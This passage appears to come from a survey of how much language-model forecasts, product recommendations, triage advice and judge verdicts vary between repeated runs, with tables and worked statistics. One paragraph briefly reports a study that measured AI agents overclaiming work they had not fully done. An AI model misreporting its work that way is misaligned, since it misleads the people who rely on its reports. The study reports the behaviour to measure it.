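| Grok 4 | 0.176 to 0.186 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.192 to 0.199 | 7 |

These estimates are rough, because the published scores have only three decimal places. They also include ordinary run-to-run noise, so the effect of wording alone may be smaller. Still, individual forecasts seem to have moved at least as much as AuditForecast's did between identical runs. "Robust" is a fair description of the models' overall accuracy, but the forecast for a single question could easily change by several points.

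Prophet Arena also gives every model the current market prices, which act as a shared anchor. A model forecasting without them may be more sensitive to wording.

### Bias, information and noise

The earlier formula for error, bias² + noise², is not enough for probability forecasts. Suppose that 28.5 per cent of a set of events happen, and a forecaster gives each one a probability of 28.5 per cent. The forecasts are right on average and never vary, so they have neither bias nor noise. But they contain no information about which events will happen.

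The statistician Ville Satopää and his colleagues developed a method that divides forecasting error into three parts. Bias is the tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is the extent to which forecasts vary with the outcomes, and noise is the variation unrelated to the outcomes. The method assumes that a hidden, normally distributed quantity determines each outcome, and it estimates the three parts from many forecasts and their outcomes.

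Noise in this sense is broader than run-to-run instability. If a model gives questions about football higher probabilities for no good reason, the method counts the difference as noise even if the forecasts are the same in every run.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the method to compare five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, that differed only in the scoring rule used to train them. During training, the model made eight forecasts for each question, and the training reinforced those that scored better than the average of the eight. All five rules were "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. They included the logarithmic score, the Brier score and Beta(8,8), which gives most weight to errors near 50 per cent.

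After training on about 7,000 past news questions, each version made five forecasts for each of 965 new ones, at temperature 1. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186. The last three columns show how much each part contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated score:

| Scoring rule used in training | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
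|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

Training on the logarithmic score and on the Brier score produced equally accurate models, but the logarithmic version gained more from lower noise and the Brier version more from better information. Turtel and colleagues found the same difference when they repeated both kinds of training with three random seeds. They suggest that low noise matters most to people who act on a single forecast. Noise matters less to people who can combine several forecasts, since taking the median of five improved every version's Brier score.

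That improvement also gives a rough estimate of run-to-run instability if we use the equation from the Prophet Arena test and treat the median as the average. By this estimate, the standard deviation between repeated forecasts fell from about 10 points before training to 6 or 7 after it. It fell even with Beta(8,8), which increased noise as measured by the three-part method. The extra noise may therefore have come from stable but irrelevant differences between questions, not from differences between runs.

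### Stable forecasts that contradict each other

A forecaster that gives the same answers on every run can still contradict itself, for example by giving both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning the same US presidential election. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters for such contradictions. They generated sets of logically related questions, put each question to the model separately, and checked the answers against ten rules.

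They measured the size of a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against it. Suppose the model's probabilities are the prices at which it will buy tickets that pay $1 if a party wins. A trader could sell it one ticket for each party at 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out no more than $1. Paleka and colleagues used a more elaborate market, in which prices respond to trades. If p is the forecast for an event and q is the forecast for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is:

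−2 × ln( √(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q) )

The profit is zero if p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 50 and 60 per cent give a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89 and 1 per cent are also 10 points away from adding up to 100, but they give a profit of about 0.057, because the same error changes the odds more when a probability is near 0 or 1.

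These are the results for four of the ten rules. The failures are those of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The correlations are between the size of a forecaster's contradictions and its Brier score, across all the forecasters in the analysis. In each cell, the first figure is for questions from forecasting websites and the second for questions based on news articles:

| Rule | o1-mini's failures | Correlation with Brier score |
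|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same forecast | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

Run-to-run noise alone causes some failures. Suppose the forecasts for an event and its opposite are both near 50 per cent, and each has a standard deviation of 4 points. Even if their long-run averages add up to 100, the sum of the two forecasts will miss 100 by at least 10 points about 8 per cent of the time. o1-mini failed this check on more than half of the sets, so it was probably either much noisier than that or inconsistent in its underlying judgments. Repeating each question several times would show which explanation is right.

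The rule about conditional probabilities was the best guide to accuracy. General ability doesn't fully explain this, since errors on a general knowledge test correlated at only 0.55 with the Brier score on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. But the forecasters came from only eight models, all now replaced, and the analysis left out any forecaster that did worse than always forecasting 50 per cent.

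Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove some kinds of contradiction. This reduced those kinds, but did not reliably reduce others or improve accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. A forecaster that always gives 50 per cent passes the checks for opposites and rewording and is perfectly stable between runs, but its forecasts provide no information about the future.

Yang and colleagues found far fewer contradictions in Prophet Arena. Models scored at least 0.99 out of 1 on a check that the chances of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 1, and between 0.90 and 0.999 on a check that, for example, bitcoin is no more likely to exceed $220,000 than $200,000. These models were mostly newer, but the task was also easier because they had market prices to guide them and apparently forecast all of an event's outcomes together, whereas Paleka and colleagues asked about each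 one separately.

### Human and simulated experts

Panels of simulated experts can show less uncertainty than panels of real ones. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help attackers in one scenario. The experts estimated the probability that an attack would succeed and quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. They gave a range around each estimate, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Language models playing experts also made estimates for the same scenario.

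The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities were often much lower. They also showed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI, whereas human estimates of how much AI would help varied more as the AI in the scenario became able to solve harder tasks.

The simulated experts had different personas, and the uncertainty includes the ranges they stated, so this does not measure run-to-run instability. A narrower spread also does not make the estimates more reliable, because experts simulated with the same model are likely to share its errors.

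Graham and colleagues found a similar narrowing in their predictions of executives' optimism. Among executives answering the survey for the first time, the model's predictions within a quarter varied only 26 per cent as much as the real answers. When the prompt included executives' earlier answers, the figure was 90 per cent.

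## How much recommendations change between runs

Language models almost never recommend exactly the same list of products twice, although a few brands appear on most lists. This variation is harmless if a buyer gets a different but equally good pair of headphones, but more serious if a model tells a patient to see a doctor in one run and to stay at home in the next.

### The SparkToro and Gumshoe study

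The best-known test of repeated recommendations appeared in January 2026. Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the audience research company SparkToro, ran it with Patrick O'Donnell, co-founder of Gumshoe, which tracks how often AI tools mention brands. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* describes how 600 volunteers put 12 fixed prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* counts 2,961 runs in November and December. The prompts asked for things such as chef's knives, cancer hospitals, science fiction novels and Volvo dealers in Los Angeles. The team turned each answer into an ordered list of names and merged different names for the same thing.

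The chance of getting the same list twice was less than 1 in 100, and the chance of getting it in the same order was close to 1 in 1,000. The lists also varied in length, from two or three names to more than ten. But some names came up almost every time. Fishkin reports in SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026) that ChatGPT named the City of Hope hospital in 69 of 71 answers about cancer care. On average, each of the three most common names for a prompt appeared in 64 per cent of ChatGPT's answers, 68 per cent of Google's and 73 per cent of Claude's.

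Consistency depended more on the question than on the tool. All three tools were fairly consistent about cloud computing providers, where Amazon and Google are hard to leave out, but inconsistent about novels. Google's tool alone named more than 200 different novels.

Hundreds of people collected the answers over two months, so besides run-to-run instability, these figures may reflect model updates and differences in location, account settings and stored memories.

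Both companies also have a commercial interest in the subject. Gumshoe sells the kind of measurement the study found useful, which is how often a brand appears across many answers. Fishkin says he expected such tracking to be worthless and that SparkToro has no stake in the result. However, the night before his talk, SparkToro had launched a feature that suggests prompts for customers to use in tracking tools.

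### Why identical lists are a severe test

Two lists can share most of their brands and still fail to match. Suppose a model chooses from ten brands, and each appears independently in 70 per cent of its lists. Two lists agree about a particular brand if both include it or both omit it:

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

They must agree about all ten brands to match, and the probability of that is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4 per cent. Yet each list contains seven brands on average, and two lists typically have about five in common. The chance of a match stays low until almost every brand is certain to appear:

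| Share of lists that include each brand | Chance that two lists agree about one brand | Chance that two lists match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 58% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 82% | 14% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% |

The example is simplified, since some brands tend to appear together in real lists. But it shows that the match rate can be below 1 per cent even when the set of frequently recommended brands is fairly stable.

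Fishkin's explanation of the odds also makes repeats sound rarer than they are. He says one would have to ask Google's AI 124 times to get the same list twice. But if any two answers have a 1 in 124 chance of matching, 14 answers give a roughly even chance of at least one match, because they form 91 pairs.

Someone who will buy only one product needs to know the flip rate of the top recommendation. The study gives enough detail to estimate this rate for the cancer hospitals. City of Hope came first in only a third of the lists that included it. Even if the same rival came first in every other answer, two answers would disagree about the first choice 44 per cent of the time. If no hospital came first more often than City of Hope, two answers would disagree at least two thirds of the time.

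The hospital figures don't fully support Fishkin's conclusion that the order is random and that a brand in first place should count the same as one in twelfth. In a random order, a hospital on a list of six would come first a sixth of the time, so City of Hope came first more often than chance unless the lists were very short. Still, the first name on a list isn't always the model's top recommendation. A cleaner test would be to ask repeatedly for a single product and count how often the answer changes.

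Amplifying's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing* reports a test of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode on 33 types of product, with four wordings of each question and three runs of each wording on each tool. The 792 conversations produced just over 1,600 recommendations, or about two each. ChatGPT's recommendations matched Google's more often than they matched its own from other runs. This is possible if one tool is much steadier than the other. If Google always recommends laptop A, and ChatGPT recommends A in 60 per cent of runs and B in the rest, ChatGPT will match Google 60 per cent of the time, but two runs of ChatGPT will match each other only 52 per cent of the time.

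### Mention rates from hours to weeks

A brand's mention rate, the share of answers that name it, is much more stable than the lists. It seems to hold even when prompts are worded very differently. Fishkin asked volunteers to write their own prompts for choosing headphones as a gift and collected 142, no two alike. Gumshoe then ran each prompt once on seven families of models. According to SparkToro, the mention rates looked almost the same as when a single prompt was repeated many times, with Bose, Sony, Apple and Sennheiser in most of the answers. As in the paraphrasing experiments on factual questions, a stable average does not mean that individual answers were stable.

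Gumshoe also estimates that 490 answers (ten prompts in seven wordings on seven models) are enough to measure a company's mention rate to within 5 percentage points, and that twenty times as many are enough to measure it to within 1 point. These figures fit the square-root rule, but they apply to the average over all seven models. Each model contributes only 70 of the 490 answers, so the margin of error for any one model is nearly 12 points.

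Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, compared repeats on the same day with repeats on different days. They put German-language questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity daily for about 45 days, then asked the same questions up to ten times in quick succession. The table shows the average overlap between the brands in two answers, measured by the Jaccard index (1 means both answers named the same brands).

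| Product area | Overlap within 24 hours | Overlap from one day to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Telecommunications | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Sporting goods | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The overlap was higher between days than within a day, whereas drift over time would have made it lower. This suggests that the two sets of data differed in some other way, but there is no sign that waiting a day made the answers less stable. The averages also hide large differences between questions, some of which had an overlap above 0.8 and others below 0.2.

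Schulte and colleagues also used a similarity measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. Day-to-day scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.30, which they took as evidence that the order of the brands changed considerably. But the scores are low partly because the lists are short. Their version of the measure stops counting at the end of the shorter list, so even two identical lists of five brands would score only 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41.

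Żatuchin (2026, *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*) measured brand mention rates over a longer period. Between September and November 2026, he repeatedly asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 54 questions about business software, such as which online shop platform to choose. In each round, he collected three answers to each question and checked each answer for four brands, which gave 216 combinations of brand and question.

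After four rounds, or 12 answers per question, 183 of the 216 combinations had the brand in either all of the answers or none of them. Three weeks later, 178 of those 183 followed the same pattern, and none had reversed. Żatuchin also used mention rates from six early answers to forecast whether a brand would appear in later ones. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.026 after 8 hours, 0.027 after 30 days and 0.033 after 52 days, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50 per cent.

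These answers were far more stable than those in the other studies. In the later rounds, the three answers disagreed about a brand in only 14 to 19 of the 216 combinations. When three answers disagree, two of the three pairs differ, so the flip rate for a brand was 4 to 6 per cent. That corresponds to an overlap of nearly 0.9 on the scale Schulte and colleagues used.

Part of the difference comes from the design. Żatuchin followed only four brands per question and counted a brand that never appeared as perfectly stable. His prompts also asked for no more than five products. Web search probably matters too. Gemini could search but almost never did, whereas in Schulte's study the pages that AI search engines cited changed even more between runs than the brands did. When Żatuchin told Gemini to search, it searched in 100 of 162 answers. The Brier score was 0.078 for those answers and 0.021 for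 the rest, although it may have searched on the harder questions.

How often AI search engines mention a brand seems fairly stable. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), a study linked to the marketing platform Ranqo, tracked 102 brands on five of these engines. In answers to questions that did not name the brand, a brand's visibility mostly held steady, though it declined slowly on ChatGPT and Perplexity.

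One model's rates predict another model's answers less accurately than its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro's earlier answers predicted those of the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash with a Brier score of 0.079, about three times the error for Pro itself. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), Żatuchin also reports that three models fully agreed on only 143 of 250 questions.

### Equally good options and incompatible advice

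Mention rates matter to companies that sell headphones, but a buyer may be happy with any of the leading brands. A change between runs does more harm when the user cannot follow both answers, as when a model tells an investor to "sell everything" in one run and "buy more" in the next, or when one answer is much worse than the other.

These cases can be hard to tell apart in long, free-form advice. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to advise the American president in an invented crisis with China over Taiwan. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all since replaced. Each model answered the same prompt 20 times at temperature 1, and the researchers repeated this procedure 20 times.

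The researchers compared pairs of answers using BERTScore, which matches each token in one text with the token closest in meaning in the other. They subtracted the similarity score from 1 to get an inconsistency score. In a separate test on general questions, replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They therefore took a score of 0.25 or more to indicate some difference in meaning. All five models gave answers that differed in meaning by this standard, and GPT-4 was the least consistent. The answers were more consistent when the models had to respond to a specific incident, perhaps because there were fewer sensible things to recommend.

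The score doesn't show whether two pieces of advice are incompatible. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73, among the highest values in the study. The first recommended talks through the United Nations, repairs to a damaged destroyer and no further deployment of troops for now. The second recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline to the other government, $200 million for faster delivery of automated defences, and permission to use flares and sound cannons against hostile boats. The second answer is more forceful, but a president could follow most of the advice in both. An answer that recommended a blockade and one that ruled it out might get a lower score because they used much the same words. It would have been more informative to measure how often the answers changed on a few key decisions, such as whether to use force.

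The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of how much wording matters. According to the abstract, equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than sampling does for most of the models. In the detailed results, however, equivalent prompts at temperature 0 caused about as much inconsistency as repeating one prompt at temperature 0.2, and clearly less than repeating it at temperature 1. Inconsistency came close to that of higher temperatures only when the prompts also changed the countries, the crisis or the adviser's role, which made them different questions.

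### Treatment advice

Medical triage is easier to score, because a patient either needs to see a doctor or does not. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested how triage advice responds to changes in a patient's message that should not matter medically. They used about 200 messages, some from cancer cases generated with GPT-4 and the rest from people asking for medical help on Reddit. They changed each message in nine ways, such as swapping the patient's gender, adding typing errors, or adding exclamations like "oh" and "wow".

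GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered every version three times at temperature 0.7. A smaller model then extracted three decisions from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or receive a test, referral or other medical resource. Because the advice might change anyway, Gourabathina and colleagues also resampled answers to the original messages and subtracted that noise floor. The table shows the extra changes in percentage points, averaged over the four models:

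| Change to the message | Manage at home | Visit a clinician | Test or other resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

A patient who rewords a message would see more changes than this, because recommendations also vary between runs of the same message. Advice on managing at home was the least stable, possibly because many replies recommend both home care and seeing a doctor. A reply such as "Rest for now, but see a doctor if the rash spreads" is hard to code as yes or no, so some of the changes may be less serious than they look.

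The changes also tended toward less care. A model withdrew care it had recommended for the original message more often when the message was altered than when the original was resampled, including for patients who clinicians thought needed that care. Averaging repeated answers to the altered message would not correct this shift.

It is easy to go wrong when comparing the stability of models with that of people. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students and concluded that the models were more sensitive to gender and style. It measured sensitivity using mutual information, which is high when the answer to the original case helps to predict the answer to the changed one. A low value does not prove that the models were unstable, because a model that always answers "no" also has a mutual information of zero. The models in the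 study were close to this, since they almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, made a stronger comparison with ten qualified physicians. They asked five models about each case three times and scored the majority answer against that of three physicians who had read the original case. GPT-4o was right 91.7 per cent of the time on the original cases, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the patient's language became more colourful.

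A more colourful message might suggest a more urgent problem, so the researchers also looked only at cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the change. This is how accuracy changed in those cases, in percentage points, averaged over two changes of gender and two of tone:

| Who answered | Manage at home | Visit a clinician | Test or other resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
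| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

Each decision is yes or no, so a net loss of 16.3 points means that Qwen's majority answer changed in at least 16.3 per cent of cases. The flip rate could be much higher, because corrected mistakes offset new ones. For the same reason, MedGemma's small losses don't show that its advice was stable. The physicians' figures are close to zero partly because the researchers had removed the cases in which the physicians' majority changed. The table therefore shows that models change their advice when physicians do not, but it doesn't measure how much more sensitive the models are overall.

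The two triage studies also differ in the direction of the changes. Altered messages led models to recommend less care in the 2025 study, but often led them to recommend more unnecessary care in the 2026 study. The direction may depend on the model or on how the question is asked, since the studies used mostly different models and the earlier one extracted decisions from free-form replies.

Physicians also disagreed with each other at times. Individual physicians matched the majority 90.5 per cent of the time on the original cases. If each physician's own vote counted towards that majority, the three split two to one on more than a quarter of decisions. When a model changes its answer in such a case, a qualified doctor might give either answer, but the change still affects whether the patient stays at home or goes to a clinic.

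## How much verdicts and ratings change between runs

A judge model can give a set of answers almost the same average score in two runs and still reach different verdicts on many of the answers. A developer who wants to know which of two AI systems is better cares about the average, but a student whose essay the model has failed needs to know how stable that one verdict is.

### The Arena-Hard reruns

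Arena-Hard is a test in which a judge model reads two AI systems' answers to the same request and decides which is better. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the test's 500 coding and mathematics prompts. The judge compared each pair twice, once in each order, and chose one of five verdicts each time. Yorke converted the verdicts to scores from −2 to 2 and averaged the two scores for each pair. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one as a loss, and zero as a tie.

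In October 2026, Yorke ran the unchanged test three times in one day, with the same version of GPT-4.1 at temperature 0. On a scale where 50 means that the two systems are equally good, GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. But between any two runs, the outcome changed for an average of 21.2 per cent of the prompts. Between the first and second runs, it changed for 105 prompts, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini.

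Most of these changes were to or from a tie, and only 2.0 per cent of prompts switched from a win for one system to a win for the other. The scoring rule caused a small share of the changes, because a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other average to 0.5, which counts as a win. Treating such results as ties lowered the rate of changes from 21.2 to 19.3 per cent.

### How changes cancel

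Suppose a model marks the same ten essays twice:

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Second run | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail |

The pass rate is 60 per cent both times, although four of the ten students got a different result.

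Changes from pass to fail and from fail to pass rarely cancel exactly, but in a large test most of them do. If k verdicts change and each is equally likely to go either way, the number of passes typically moves by about √k. With 500 essays and 100 changed verdicts, that is 10 passes, or 2 percentage points. With 10,000 essays and the same flip rate of 20 per cent, 2,000 verdicts change, but the pass rate typically moves by less than half a percentage point. A larger test makes the pass rate steadier, but each student's verdict is still just as likely to change.

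Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 200 proofs at two levels of reasoning effort and agreed with the human graders' pass-or-fail decisions on 84.0 per cent of them both times. Ten of its decisions changed between the two levels, so five changes must have removed a disagreement with the human graders and the other five must have created one.

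The total changes if most changes in verdict go the same way, as they did when typing errors altered Llama's verdicts. Yorke found the same effect with instructions that made the judge give its verdict without any reasoning and also left out several other steps. When these replaced the usual instructions, 31.4 per cent of prompts became ties, only 6.2 per cent stopped being ties, and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by 4.1 points.

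A one-point change can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. Yorke's three identical runs would have placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models.

### Differences between judges

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found lower flip rates in a larger test. Four judges compared fixed answers from ten models with those of a reference model, ten times each at temperature 0. The table shows how often two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison, for an older version of Arena-Hard and for AlpacaEval 2, a similar test:

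| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% |

The true rates may be higher, because the service may have answered some repeated requests from a stored copy.

No model went from beating the reference model overall to losing to it with any judge Ayyagari used, but the rankings were less stable. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three models on Arena-Hard changed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never changed a verdict, but the top five under Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed in at least 36 per cent of pairs because two models were nearly tied for fifth place.

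Yorke suggests the output format may be the main reason for the gap between these rates and 21.2 per cent. When GPT-4.1 gave only a verdict, 2.0 to 7.0 per cent of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 17.7 to 21.2 per cent when it reasoned first. However, Ayyagari's judges also wrote an explanation before their verdict, so format can't be the whole reason. Yorke also chose two systems for their nearly equal published scores, which produces many close comparisons, and each outcome depended on two verdicts instead of one.

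Newer judges are fairly stable between identical runs, but some are sensitive to the order of the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 17 judges in March and April 2026 at temperature 0, with built-in reasoning switched off or limited where possible. These are some of the results on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers:

| Judge | Runs that differed from the majority verdict | Verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places |
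|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 11.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.7% | 18.1% |

Qwen3-8B was the most stable judge across repeats of the same prompt, but swapping the answers changed nearly a fifth of its verdicts.

Numerical ratings also vary between runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that the ratings of 12 judge models changed with the random seed and clustered near the top of the scale, where a one-point change can reverse the order of two answers. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that Qwen 3's ratings were more consistent between runs than those of the older Llama 3.1, but that newer, larger models still often fell short of the usual standards for reliability.

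Some judging tasks give much steadier results. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a judge classified how AI agents had reported work they had not fully done. It judged each of 774 cases eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1 per cent of them. Resampling the verdicts moved the study's main percentages by less than one percentage point. When verdicts on a case differed, they were mostly split between two neighbouring categories, explicit overclaims and reports that were merely misleading.

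### Close calls and yes-or-no answers

To see where outcomes change, Yorke sorted the prompts by the size of the judge's preference in one run and then compared two other runs:

| Size of preference (0 = tie, 2 = strongest) | Outcomes that changed on a rerun |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

The pattern is even clearer for a judge that gives a probability. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. In September 2026, they used it to check submissions against rubrics (lists of criteria, such as whether a student's chemistry answer mentions a particular fact). Over five runs, 2.9 per cent of its yes-or-no verdicts on the chemistry answers changed, all with average probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6.

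Jev's judgments also changed little in other tests. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), Jev made the same choice in all 50 repeated comparisons, and its probabilities shifted by 1.4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that no decisions changed in 96 repeated requests, but four changed in 48 rewordings.

A yes-or-no verdict, like a forecast near a cutoff, can reverse when the opinion behind it has hardly changed, and it can stay the same when the probability falls much further, such as from 95 to 80 per cent. Reporting the probability avoids both problems.

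When a language model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict, a single reply may not show that a case was close. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-5.6 Luna judge 82 combinations of submission and criterion twice, and it gave the same verdict both times on 71 (86.6 per cent). With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 92 per cent. Luna's temperature was fixed at 1, so its verdicts depended partly on random draws.

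Making a judge pick a winner has a similar effect. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models compared pairs of good answers 50 times each. When the models scored each answer separately, the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 on average. When they had to pick a winner, an average of 13.6 per cent of runs went against the majority choice. The rate was 4 to 6 per cent for the median question, but above 20 per cent for 28 per cent of questions. The answers' order was random in each run, so some of these changes reflect a preference for the first answer rather than chance.

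### Court-style verdicts

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked four models, all now obsolete, to decide 500 American federal appeals on which the real judges had split. OpenAI's o1 summarised each case, changed the names and wrote the best arguments for both sides. The models had to think step by step before deciding which side should win. They answered each question 20 times at temperature 0, except for o1, which had a fixed temperature of 1 and answered only 50 of the questions.

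| Model | Cases in which each side won at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 (10.6%) |
| o1 | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 (50.4%) |

As in the paraphrasing tests, these figures are higher than the chance that two runs disagree. Across the 500 cases, two GPT-4o runs would have disagreed only 4 per cent of the time if every unstable case had split 19 to 1, and 23 per cent of the time if every one had split 10 to 10. Many cases had only a few verdicts that differed from the rest, so the actual rate was probably well below 23 per cent.

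A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently. One case, for example, depended on whether a limit on commercial speech went further than necessary. The models struck down the limit when they concluded that it did, and otherwise upheld it.

*A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions* (Ng, Reese and Zeneli, 2025), a small hackathon study, seems to show the opposite. Llama-3.3-70B and a DeepSeek model decided 40 US Supreme Court cases 20 times each. The average agreement share was 1.00 for Llama and 0.985 for DeepSeek.

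Part of the conflict comes from the use of different measures. An agreement share of 0.985 over 800 verdicts means that 12 verdicts went against the majority for their case, and these could come from as few as 2 cases or as many as 12. By Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's measure, DeepSeek was therefore unstable on between 5 and 30 per cent of cases, a range that overlaps with the rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The difference in measures does not explain Llama's perfect score.

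The most likely explanation is that Ng and colleagues told the models to answer TRUE or FALSE before giving their reasons, so differences in the reasoning couldn't change the verdict. Yorke's much lower flip rates for verdicts without reasoning fit this explanation. Ng and colleagues also found that the reasons varied more than the verdicts, so the models' views of a case may have been less settled than the verdicts suggest.

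The two studies also used different cases. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose cases that had divided the judges, and told o1 to make both sides equally strong. Ng and colleagues found stable verdicts, which probably weren't due to the models remembering famous rulings, even though the cases kept their real names and dates. Llama matched the Court's decision in only 47.5 per cent of cases and DeepSeek in 45 per cent, while always ruling for the first party would have matched it in 70 per cent. Giving both prompts to the same models on the same cases would show how much the order of verdict and reasoning matters. Neither study varied the question's format, although doing so changed many verdicts in the insurance disputes.

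### Systems with several steps and several hosts

Small differences have more chances to grow in a system that combines several model calls. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) studies TRUST, a system that grades political statements from A to E. Three models, acting as a critical, a balanced and a charitable reader, score each statement's factual argument, respect for others and emotional appeal. If their scores differ too much, each model sees the others' scores and reasons and may revise its own scores.

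Dietrich ran 30 statements five times with each of four sets of models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and measured how far the models moved towards each other's scores. The standard deviation of this movement was about 40 to 90 per cent of its average. It was zero for one statement and more than twice the average for another, partly because a small difference in the first scores could determine whether the models revised them at all. These figures cover only the revisions. The final grades may be steadier because the system takes the median of the three models' scores.

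The companies that host a model may also affect its verdicts. Grayzel had three open-weight models mark the same 200 proofs four times, through a service that routes requests to various hosting companies. One company handled about 93 per cent of the requests to Gemma-4-31B, whose agreement with human graders had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. Ten companies shared the requests to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose agreement varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Different hosts may use different hardware and software, which can change the rounding described earlier.

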